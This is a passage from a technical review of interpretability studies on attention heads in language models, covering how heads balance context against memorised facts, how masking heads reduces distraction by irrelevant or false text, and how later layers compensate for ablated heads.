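Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the word to repeat and to the subject, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it promotes each answer. The answer from the context scores higher if $C_3 e^{C_1}$ is larger than $C_4 e^{C_2}$.

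Suppose *T* is 10, $C_1$ is 3, $C_2$ is 2, and the other two constants are 1. The context answer then gets 0.57 and the memorised answer 0.21. If we remove the first head, the labels disappear and the second head reads mainly the subject, so the scores become 0.06 and 0.45. The second head has changed from a context head to a memory head, although its weights are the same.

Removing both heads leaves the model guessing at random. JuICE instead removes the first head and subtracts the second head's stored output. This gives the context answer a score of 0.06 − 0.57 = −0.51 and the memorised answer a score of 0.45 − 0.21 = +0.24, so the model outputs the memorised answer.

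In this example, though, removing only the first head would have been enough. The proof shows that JuICE is better than removing both heads, but not that a second run is necessary.

The overlap of roles is also hard to avoid in this model because its second layer has only one head to do both jobs, while a real model could divide them among many heads. The researchers prove that training can produce such a head, but they assume the first layer has already learned its role and replace softmax attention with a simpler linear version. Their theory shows how a head could acquire two roles, but it doesn't establish that heads 9.3 and 13.5 in Gemma work this way.

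### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

JuICE's stored outputs vary with the prompt, but it uses the same heads throughout an answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how the active retrieval heads change while a model writes. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test whose needle contained a random string of letters and digits, and counted a head as active for a token if it copied that token from the needle.

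| Model | Heads active per token, on average | Heads active at least once | Overlap between consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 37% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 50% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 51% |

The overlap is the number of heads active for both tokens divided by the number active for either. In Llama 3.1 8B, then, most of the active heads change from one token to the next.

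Lin and colleagues used the same measure to compare the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that were most active on average. The overlap was 35% in Llama 3.1 8B and fell to 12% when they extended the list to 100 heads. They conclude that the active heads are not simply drawn from a slightly larger fixed set.

The active heads change constantly, but the paper's own figures suggest that nearly all of them come from a fixed pool of about 100. A long list scores badly on this measure even if it contains every active head. With 13 active heads on average, a list of 100 could score at most 13%, so a score of 12.4% means that it contained at least 95% of the active heads. The same calculation gives at least 89% for Qwen3-8B and about 99% for the other three models.

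For each token, the researchers also ran the model normally to find the active heads, then removed those heads and generated the token again. Llama 3.1 8B then failed to repeat the string at almost every text length and position. Removing the same average number of heads from the fixed list, or at random, caused failures in only some cases.

This comparison favours the changing set, because that set targets exactly the heads copying the current token and can remove many more different heads over a whole answer than the fixed set does. The test is also strict, because a single wrong character counts as failure.

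When the researchers removed five or more active heads, several heads from the fixed top 20 became active and partly compensated. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had removed 20 active heads. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, a head counted as active if it gave enough of its attention to the supporting facts. Removing sets of heads that varied with the input also reduced performance more than removing fixed sets on this dataset.

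A list of heads that changes with the input can guide a repair only if a program can predict it. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's final internal state, then used five predicted heads to choose which parts of the context the model could see. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 45.6% of questions correctly with the predicted heads, 39.8% with five fixed heads and 27.2% with random ones.

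This advantage was not consistent. Llama 3.2 3B did better with fixed heads (42.8%) than with predicted ones (38.4%), and the other three models gained less than two points from using predicted heads. With ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted heads led by only 0.6 points, and both methods did much worse than with five.

### What a fixed list can represent

A list of important heads can remain accurate after a model is trained to follow instructions, as long as the kind of prompt stays the same. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their instruction-trained versions. In each kind of conflict, at least eight of the ten most important heads were the same before and after this training, and only two or three heads per family switched between favouring memory and context. Removing five context heads from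 the base version of Gemma 3 4B reduced context answers in one-sentence conflicts from 87% to about 4%, while removing random late heads made almost no difference.

The instruction-trained models followed a false sentence only 22% to 37% of the time, but followed a coherent false passage 88% to 99% of the time. Pandere and colleagues compared the lists of heads before and after training, but did not test whether heads chosen for one kind of conflict would also control how the model responds to the other.

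A list of heads found using one kind of conflict may not work for another. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on contradictory facts about the same person, so the conflict was entirely within parametric memory. They tried several interventions, including JuICE, and found no evidence of universal heads that resolve such conflicts. Their interventions were also much less effective for real people and events than for invented people.

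Heads with several functions seem to be common. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve types, such as attending to the previous token. After excluding attention that rests on a default token, the most common type made up less than a quarter of the median head's attention. This result measures what heads attend to, not how they affect the answer, but it is a reason to doubt that one label can describe most heads.

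A fixed list can still identify heads worth monitoring. Ye and colleagues chose their retrieval heads because the method for finding them had worked well across many subjects and long-context tasks. DySCO reads these heads' attention for each token, so the words it selects can change even though the list stays the same.

A fixed list of heads with fixed coefficients can't handle a head that needs opposite changes on different prompts. To promote context in Gemma, one would weaken head 9.3 when the false statement is a single sentence, but leave it alone or strengthen it when the statement is a paragraph. JuICE discards such heads, which makes its list more reliable but loses whatever they could have contributed. Using them would require a coefficient that depends on the prompt.

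## When following the context more closely does harm

PH3, PEAR and JuICE can all make a model rely more on its prompt, but none of them checks whether the prompt is true or relevant, so the model may also copy more from bad text. Some of this copying has nothing to do with meaning, since a word can become a more likely answer merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect contextual entrainment.

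### How a stray word gains probability

They took questions from LRE, a collection of facts sorted by relation, such as countries and their capitals. Before each question they placed a true fact of the same kind, a true fact of an unrelated kind, a single random word, or a false statement about a different subject. All five models tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, gave higher logits to words from the added text. Even the random word "Promotion" became a more likely answer to a question about the colour of a mango's flesh.

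Such words usually started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the added text could multiply this by 10 to 100. The increase is often too small to change the answer, but it can matter when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Induction heads do not explain the effect, because they copy a word only when the text before it occurs again, and the text before "Promotion" does not.

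False statements produced more entrainment than true ones. The effect was not a knowledge conflict, because the statement and the question were about different subjects. For example, the false statement that the capital of Germany is Moscow came before a question about the capital of Nigeria.

Some of the context's influence is useful. For example, Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but favoured "Spanish" after a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia. Copy-suppressing heads such as L10H7 probably limit the harmful influence, so weakening them to make a model follow its context more closely could increase entrainment.

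### Training an on-off switch for every head

Niu and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by training a mask, a set of switches that multiply each head's output by 1 or 0. They trained all the switches together, because heads can affect one another. The difficulty is that gradient descent needs small changes to have small effects, while a switch either flips or stays as it is. They solved this with a Gumbel-sigmoid relaxation, which works as follows:

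1. Give each head a trainable number *l*. The function σ turns it into the probability that the head stays on, so *l* = 2 means 88%.
2. At each training step, add random noise *g* to *l* and convert the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{l + g}{\tau}\right)$$

3. Keep the head if *s* is above 0.5 and remove it otherwise. The temperature τ controls how sharply *s* changes with *l*.
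4. Run the model with these switches and calculate the loss. When working out how to adjust *l*, use the gradient of the smooth number *s* in place of the switch's own gradient, which is zero almost everywhere.

The loss rewards a low score for the distracting word, a high score for the correct one, and few removed heads:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{logit}(\text{distracting}) - \text{logit}(\text{correct}) + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{i}\big(1-\sigma(l_i)\big)$$

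Here |*H*| is the number of heads and λ sets the penalty for removing them. The original paper prints σ(*l*) in the last term, which would reward removing more heads. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses the form shown here, which matches the stated aim.

For capitals, the search selected 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. For other relations, it selected between 30 and 110. These are the average results on capitals that were not in the training set:

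| | All heads, no distractor | All heads, distractor | 36 removed, no distractor | 36 removed, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct capital | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Correct capital's lead | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Rank of the distracting word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

Removing the heads almost eliminated the rise in the distracting word's logit. But the correct capital ranked first on average in all four conditions, so the removal changed the runners-up, not the answer. The removal also overcorrected, giving the correct capital a larger lead than it had without any distractor. This lowers the loss, which keeps falling as the lead grows. With λ = 1, as in this experiment, removing another head adds only about 0.001 to the loss.

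The mask seemed to do little harm elsewhere. Scores on spelling correction and translation, taught through examples in the prompt, fell by at most about 3 points. The results on other relations are harder to trust. For all 15 relations, the paper reports that the altered model had the answer among its top three words exactly as often as among its top ten, which suggests an error in the table.

### Do the heads carry over to other facts?

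Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, because each search returned a different set of heads. If so, a repair for retrieved documents would need a separate mask for every kind of fact. Two studies in 2026 found more overlap than this conclusion suggests.

Liu and Chu extended the question from single words to whole sentences. In June 2026 they reported tests on 26 models, measuring how much a sentence's average log-probability per token rises when the sentence is already in the prompt. It rose in all the models they examined closely. On questions about opinions, the rise shrank slowly with model size, from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

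Distracting text also lowered accuracy. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.4% of LRE questions correctly without added text, 44.7% after a true statement about another subject, and 22.4% after a false statement about the subject of the question. The instruction-trained version's accuracy fell much less, from 79.2% without added text to 73.0% after the true statement and 55.3% after the false one.

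For six models, they then trained one mask for each of 16 relations. They changed the loss so that it largely stops rewarding further changes once the model prefers its own answer to the copied sentence, and added a penalty for altering the model's predictions on prompts without added text. Heads that at least eight of the 16 masks removed became the "shared heads", 2% to 4% of each model's total. The table gives averages over the six models:

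| Heads removed | Rise in log-probability per token | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, after a true statement about another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Chosen for each relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

A rise of 2.02 means each token became about 7.5 times as likely on average. The masks for single relations removed nearly all of this rise, but accuracy after a distracting statement improved by only 1.4 points. The gap between accuracy with and without a distracting statement narrowed from 16.8 to 8.6 points, mainly because the masks made the model worse when there was no distraction. Masking the shared heads gave a better trade-off. It halved entrainment and lowered accuracy on questions without a distracting statement by 2.3 points.

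Liu and Chu say this leaves performance essentially unchanged. That is fair for the instruction-trained models, but the base version of Gemma 2 9B lost 8.7 points. Its accuracy after a distracting statement rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%, so entrainment heads cannot account for most of its errors. The shared heads also came from the same 16 relations used in the test, so the result does not show that they would work on a new relation.

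Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this directly in October in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They used 19 relations in four families, such as parts of objects and kinds of animals or plants. Each prompt put a true fact, the distractor, before a parallel question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept only cases in which the model preferred the right answer without the distractor and the distractor reduced that answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits.

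They removed the 80 highest-ranked heads from each search, about 8% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and measured recovery:

$$R = \frac{\text{lead after removal} - \text{lead with distractor}}{\text{lead without distractor} - \text{lead with distractor}}$$

If a distractor cuts Beijing's lead over Tokyo from 6 to 3 and removing heads raises it to 5.4, the recovery is 0.8. A value above 1 means the intervention overcorrects.

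Heads found on one relation recovered an average of 0.84 on relations from other families and 0.96 on other relations from the same family. The sets therefore transfer well, but they work best on the relation that produced them. Searches on single relations also kept finding the same heads. Of the 80 heads found by searching all relations together, 75 appeared in at least one of the narrower sets.

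| How the researchers chose the 80 heads | Recovery | Right answer in top three, prompts without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0 | 82.9% |
| Search over all relations | 1.46 | 84.1% |
| Search over one family | 1.31 | 82.2% |
| Search on the target relation | 1.40 | 78.5% |
| Random | −0.09 | not reported |

The search over all relations gave the strongest effect without lowering the score on these ordinary prompts. Narrow searches did more harm. The set found on capitals lowered the score from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the score on naming constellations from 85.6% to 41.7%. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs for ordinary recall, while a head must reduce distraction across many relations to rank highly in a mixed search.

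Zero ablation probably exaggerates the heads' normal role in entrainment. When the researchers instead replaced the shared heads' outputs with those produced without the distractor, the recovery was 0.60. This result still supports a real role for the shared heads, since the recovery was only 0.07 for heads that few searches had selected.

Removing the shared heads also made the model somewhat worse at using helpful context. It did not affect simple spelling and translation tasks. But on a set of harder tasks in which the prompt defines invented associations, the right answer was among the model's top ten words 61.0% of the time, down from 66.9%, though the share of right first choices did not change. A model also has to learn associations from the prompt when it uses a retrieved document, so a fix for distraction needs to be tested on tasks like these.

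### Avoiding an answer instead of ignoring a sentence

The tests on capitals and constellations did not check what happens when an added sentence points towards the right answer. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, did this with medical exam questions. They added a sentence that is irrelevant to the case but suggests a particular wrong option. In one question, the right answer is smudge cells, but an added sentence about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers leads the model to choose teardrop cells. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points on questions with such sentences.

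The researchers trained head masks on 382 questions, using the sentence-level method with a loss adapted to these distractors. They compared up to 130 masks per model on 887 other questions, looking for one that kept accuracy on unaltered questions within 2 points of the original. Only one of the five models, OLMo 2 7B, had such a mask. For the other four, they chose the mask with the best combined accuracy on altered and unaltered questions.

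They then tested the masks on new questions, including a version in which the added sentence hints at the correct option. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after masking, with the two kinds of added sentence averaged:

| Model | Heads removed | No added sentence | Hint at a wrong option | Hint at the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 64.7% → 54.8% | 35.0% → 55.3% | 83.1% → 36.2% |
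| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 61.7% → 55.8% | 40.2% → 58.8% | 71.3% → 22.3% |
| Llama 3 Meerkat 8B | 83 | 62.7% → 56.7% | 37.5% → 56.1% | 79.0% → 36.2% |
| Phi-4 | 250 | 70.6% → 63.6% | 50.7% → 64.8% | 80.6% → 36.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 137 | 43.0% → 40.5% | 20.8% → 40.9% | 73.5% → 26.1% |

The masks made the models avoid whatever option the sentence suggested. If the models had ignored the sentence, accuracy in the last column would have dropped only to about the level without an added sentence. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy instead fell to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

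Each trained mask had five random counterparts that removed the same number of heads from each layer. The random masks lowered accuracy on unaltered questions by 14 to 27 points on average, compared with 2 to 10 for the trained masks, and also lowered accuracy when the hint was wrong. The trained masks' gains therefore depend on which heads they remove. When the hint was right, the random masks did much less damage than the trained ones, leaving Llama's accuracy at about 58%. The avoidance of the hint therefore also comes from the choice of heads.

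The training examples may explain this. They included only sentences that had led the model to a wrong answer, and the loss fell as the suggested option's score fell. A mask that makes the model avoid that option therefore satisfies the loss just as well as one that makes it ignore the sentence. Adding sentences that hint at the right answer to the training set might produce a better mask, but Hong and colleagues do not report trying this.

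Blocking all attention to the added sentence instead produced average accuracies of 64.4% with wrong hints and 65.0% with right ones in the first four models. The two should be nearly equal if the models ignore the sentence, but this method requires knowing which sentence to block.

### Intrusion heads

An irrelevant sentence can also lower the logit of the right answer without promoting a rival answer. In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), placing "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, although the added sentence does not mention a capital.

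To find heads involved in this loss, they run each question with and without an irrelevant text and compute

$$s_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a^{(n)} \max\left(0,\; d^{(n)}_{\text{without}} - d^{(n)}_{\text{with}}\right)$$

The number *a* is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last token to the irrelevant text, and *d* is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit. If 40% of a head's attention goes to the sentence about computers and the head's contribution to the "Berlin" logit falls from 1.5 to 0.9, its score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The highest-scoring heads are called intrusion heads.

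In Llama 3.1 8B, short unrelated facts lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average but reduced its lead over the best competitor by only 0.28, because the competitor's logit also fell. The harm was much clearer with longer irrelevant paragraphs, which lowered the right answer's logit by 1.88 and its lead by 1.20.

Support for "Berlin" fell mostly because the question contributed less to it. When the heads attend to "Computers" in the irrelevant text, they have less attention left for "Germany" and "capital". The irrelevant text itself mainly added support for words like "Computers".

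The researchers tested the heads' role by keeping the irrelevant text in the prompt but replacing each head's output at the last token with the output it gives when the prompt contains only the question. This raised the right answer's logit more than doing the same to matched control heads. Moving the outputs only part of the way toward their question-only values raised the logit less.

Restoring outputs is a useful test, but it is impractical as a repair because it needs a second run on a prompt without the irrelevant text. It can also remove much of the benefit of helpful text. Restoring the outputs of all the heads in the middle third of Llama's layers recovered 54% to 61% of the lost logit, but the same operation removed 68% of the gain from a sentence that gave the correct answer.

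Their practical substitute is to block attention from the last token to the context in about ten intrusion heads per model, leaving out heads that also retrieve useful evidence. If *P* is what a head brings from the blocked text and *U* is what it brings from everything else, masking changes its output from *P* + *U* to

$$h_{\text{masked}} = \frac{U}{1-a}$$

With *a* = 0.4, masking removes *P* and makes *U* about 1.67 times as large. Zero ablation would remove both.

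Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads on simple factual questions, then masked the same heads on two sets of mathematics problems, HotpotQA, and a set of questions about medical abstracts. Across four models with about 7 billion parameters, masking recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Masking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve evidence, recovered only 31%. Replacing the last token's entire residual stream at one layer with its value from the clean prompt recovered 98%, but this requires having the clean prompt, which could be used instead.

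None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads was among the entrainment heads that the researchers used for comparison. A mask trained to stop the model from copying stray words may therefore miss heads through which irrelevant text weakens the right answer. The intrusion mask is also limited, because the user has to specify which part of the prompt counts as context and the mask does not detect whether that text is relevant.

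### What could tell a good document from a bad one?

A fixed coefficient or mask contains no information about a new document's quality, so that information has to come from elsewhere in the model or from outside it.

Hong and colleagues take the first approach. Their method, EXCISE, blocks at most one sentence per question:

1. Block attention to each sentence in turn and measure how much the model's leading answer loses of its lead over the runner-up. Select the sentence whose removal costs it the most.
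2. Run that sentence and the rest of the case separately through the model, and compare their internal vectors at one layer.
3. Block the sentence only if it fits the rest of the case unusually badly compared with the other sentences.

The second step is necessary because the most influential sentence is often an important symptom. Accuracy on unaltered questions fell by 8 to 10 points without this step, but by only 1.5 to 2.1 points with it in the three models tested. Accuracy on questions with misleading sentences rose by 16.7 to 22.8 points with the step included. The method needs about 25 runs per question, takes 18 to 20 times as long as a normal answer, and works only with a fixed list of options. It also tests whether a sentence fits, not whether it is true, so a false claim about the patient's disease could easily pass.

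*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes credibility scores from outside the model and rescales them so that the least credible document in the prompt gets 0 and the most credible gets 1. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention to each document by that document's rescaled score, then adjusts the weights to add up to 1 again. To select the heads, the researchers blocked each head's attention to a known false document and measured how much the probability of the false answer fell, averaged over 100 questions.

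They tested CrAM with four retrieved Wikipedia passages and one false document that GPT-3.5 had written. In one setting the scores were perfect, and in the other GPT-3.5 assigned them. The table gives the percentage of exact matches:

| Model and dataset | No repair | CrAM, perfect scores | Four Wikipedia passages only | CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores | Low-scoring documents deleted, GPT-3.5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
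| Qwen1.5-7B, Natural Questions | 10.5 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 25.0 | 52.9 | 55.3 | 52.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 11.9 | 33.6 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 28.0 | 59.9 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 16.0 | 36.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 36.8 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 57.7 |

CrAM greatly reduced the harm from the false document. Choosing the heads mattered most in Llama 3 8B, where applying the change to every head lowered the score on Natural Questions from 36.9% to 22.4%.

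Most of the benefit comes from the scores, however. With perfect scores, deleting the false document and keeping the four Wikipedia passages gives nearly the same average result as CrAM (45.3% against 46.1%). CrAM's lead on Natural Questions may depend on how the false documents happen to be written. Deng and colleagues point out that some of them name the correct answer in order to deny it, so the model can still pick it up. With GPT-3.5's imperfect scores, CrAM beat deletion by 1.4 to 4.5 points, which is better evidence for reducing the influence of doubtful documents instead of discarding them.

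The rescaling can also make the selected heads ignore a document that is probably reliable. If three documents score 8, 9 and 10 out of 10, the one that scores 8 gets no attention in those heads. If every document has the same score, the formula divides by zero.

GPT-3.5 also wrote the false documents that it later scored, and the questions concerned established facts. To judge documents about recent events, a scorer would need evidence beyond its own memory, such as the document's source or independent reports. A credibility score does not measure relevance, even when it is accurate, so CrAM would give full weight to a true but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a parrot's feathers.

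## Why changing a few heads often falls short

Changing a few heads often has less effect than their scores suggest. One reason is that later layers undo part of the change. Many other heads also affect the choice between two answers, as do the MLPs, which an intervention on heads does not modify.

### How later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers react when an earlier layer's output is replaced. They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each of the 32 layers, they compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

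In most layers, replacing the layer's output did less damage than its direct contribution suggested, even though the replacement also deprived later layers of information. When the researchers removed the attention in layer 18, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and after the removal they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

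Wang and colleagues suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model. But Chinchilla also has them and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

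$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

How much the rest of the model compensated for an ablated head varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it hardly compensated, and sometimes it overcorrected, leaving the right word with a higher logit than before the ablation. The final normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough.

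Much of the rest came from a few MLP neurons, the units inside an MLP. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP often made up for a tenth or more of one head's contribution. But different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons in more than 16% of the cases examined. Switching off a fixed list of neurons would therefore not prevent the compensation.

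### How a strong head can look weak

Suppose a memory head adds 3 to the logit of "Warsaw", and "Warsaw" leads "London" by 2. A late MLP works against "Warsaw", and a backup head supports it slightly. Removing the memory head changes what both of them do:

| Contribution to Warsaw's lead | Nothing removed | Memory head removed | Memory head and backup removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory head | +3 | 0 | 0 |
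| Late MLP | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Backup head | +0.2 | +1 | 0 |
| Everything else | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **+2** | **+0.6** | **−0.4** |

The memory head adds 3 logits to "Warsaw", but removing it lowers the logit by only 1.4 because the rest of the model compensates. The model still gives the memorised answer. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them would place this head below one that adds only 1.5 logits and whose removal triggers no compensation.

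The backup head looks even less important, because removing it alone causes a drop of only 0.2. But removing both heads causes a drop of 2.4, 1.5 times the sum of their separate effects, and changes the answer to "London".

### Is compensation predictable?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of self-repair follows a simple rule, although Rushing and Nanda thought it was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict.

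Instead of only switching these neurons off, the researchers set their signal to different strengths, λ. A strength of 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 gives the neuron the value it would have for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component *r* to the verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

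If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component counteracts the signal, but steadily less as the signal weakens. For example, with $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the component subtracts 1 from the verdict when the signal is at full strength and 0.5 when it is at half strength.

Of the 81 later components tested, 52 were such counterweights and 16 moved in the same direction as the signal. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers tested only components linked to words for truth or falsity. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The rule also fitted seven of the ten heads the researchers could test in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John.

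On this account, the counterweights oppose the signal even in an unaltered model. Weakening a head instead of removing it would not avoid compensation, since halving the signal would still produce about half as much compensation as removing it. This linear relationship held only for strengths between −1 and 1, and the response levelled off below −1. This may help explain why strong reversals, such as Yu and colleagues' coefficient of −6.8 in GPT-2 XL, can work where milder changes do not, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test rescaled heads.

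The next layer may also partly cancel the effect of strengthening a head. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, many layers partly reverse the previous layer's output, even on ordinary text with nothing changed in the model. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to that output. If the same is true of single heads, doubling a head's output would also increase how much the next layer removes. However, the study measured only whole layers, and it found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi.

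### Compensation shrinks in larger models

Much of the early work on compensation used small models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, again using sentences in which the model has to retrieve the right one of two names. They removed retrieval heads and split the result into parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

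Here *D* is the removed heads' direct contribution to the right name's lead, and *H* is how much that lead falls when they are removed. The other terms are the parts of the lead that the rest of the model restores. *R* comes from suppressing heads subtracting less, *B* from other heads and MLPs contributing more, and *N* from the final normalisation.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
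| Total compensation | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss that remained | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| What suppressing heads subtract in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Compensation more than made up for the damage in the smallest model, but about three quarters of the damage remained in the largest. One reason is that suppressing heads do less in the larger model, so there is less suppression to release. Other heads also responded less, making up for about 80% of the damage left after this release in the 410M model but only about 9% in the 12B model.

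Removing a head may therefore measure its importance more accurately in a large model. But size is not the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues found 70% compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed whole attention layers and studied the recall of memorized facts, while Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads and studied the retrieval of names from the prompt.

### Removing the backups as well

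One response to compensation is to look for the backups and remove them too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the effect of removing each head both in the intact model and after removing a starting set of heads. The heads whose effect grows most are the likely backups.

When the researchers removed the three main heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small, the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

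The search is slow because it needs two runs per head for every prompt. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, that would be about 2,000 runs per prompt. The search also needs a correct starting set. When it started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the success rate fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In twelve further tests, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head compensated. The experiments also did not involve conflicts between memory and context. A repair would need its own test with all the changes applied together, since changes that help separately can interfere when combined.

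### How many heads affect the answer?

Even without compensation, changing a few heads may not change an answer, because those heads may contribute too little to it. Pham and colleagues measured how the effect grows with the number of heads, using conflicts between two memorised facts. They trained GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B on biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of them, a second biography gave a different university or employer.

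The researchers asked each model to complete a sentence about one of these people, then replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from a copy of the model that had seen only one version of each biography. They counted how often this changed the answer to match that version.

As they increased the share of heads from 1% to 15%, the success rate rose sharply at first and then levelled off:

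| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | OPT-2.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 1,200 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,152 |
| Share at which the curve begins to flatten | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| The same, in heads | 60 | 26 | 20 | 23 |
| Success with the best 5 heads in one layer | 10.8% | 44.9% | 49.4% | 31.8% |
| Success with all the heads in one layer | 21.4% | 61.9% | 66.5% | 58.6% |
| Success with 30 heads from any layer | 68.1% | 80.5% | 97.8% | 92.1% |

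The curve bends before thirty heads for three of the models, but thirty is only halfway to the bend for GPT-2 XL. Pham and colleagues attribute GPT-2 XL's weaker results to its large number of heads. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B has almost as many heads and needs far fewer of them changed. The relevant heads must also be less concentrated in GPT-2 XL.

The replacement outputs may also have been a worse match for GPT-2 XL than for the other three models. On people with only one biography, its two copies ranked the same word most likely in 85.6% of cases, while the copies of the others always did. But GPT-2 XL also did worst when the researchers replaced a whole attention layer with outputs from the same copy, so this mismatch is probably not the main cause.

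The 30 heads were different for each question. When the researchers used a fixed list of heads that ranked highly on at least half of the questions, success fell to 51.5% in Qwen3-4B, with 24 heads, and to 4.7% in GPT-2 XL, where only five heads qualified. Choosing heads for each question avoids this drop but requires knowing both competing answers in advance.

Conflicts between memory and context may be less spread out. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 use to answer from a text and from memory. To make the models answer from the text, they replaced the right answer in the text with a plausible false one, for example placing an Antarctic mountain in Africa. To make the models answer from memory, they replaced the answer with a dash.

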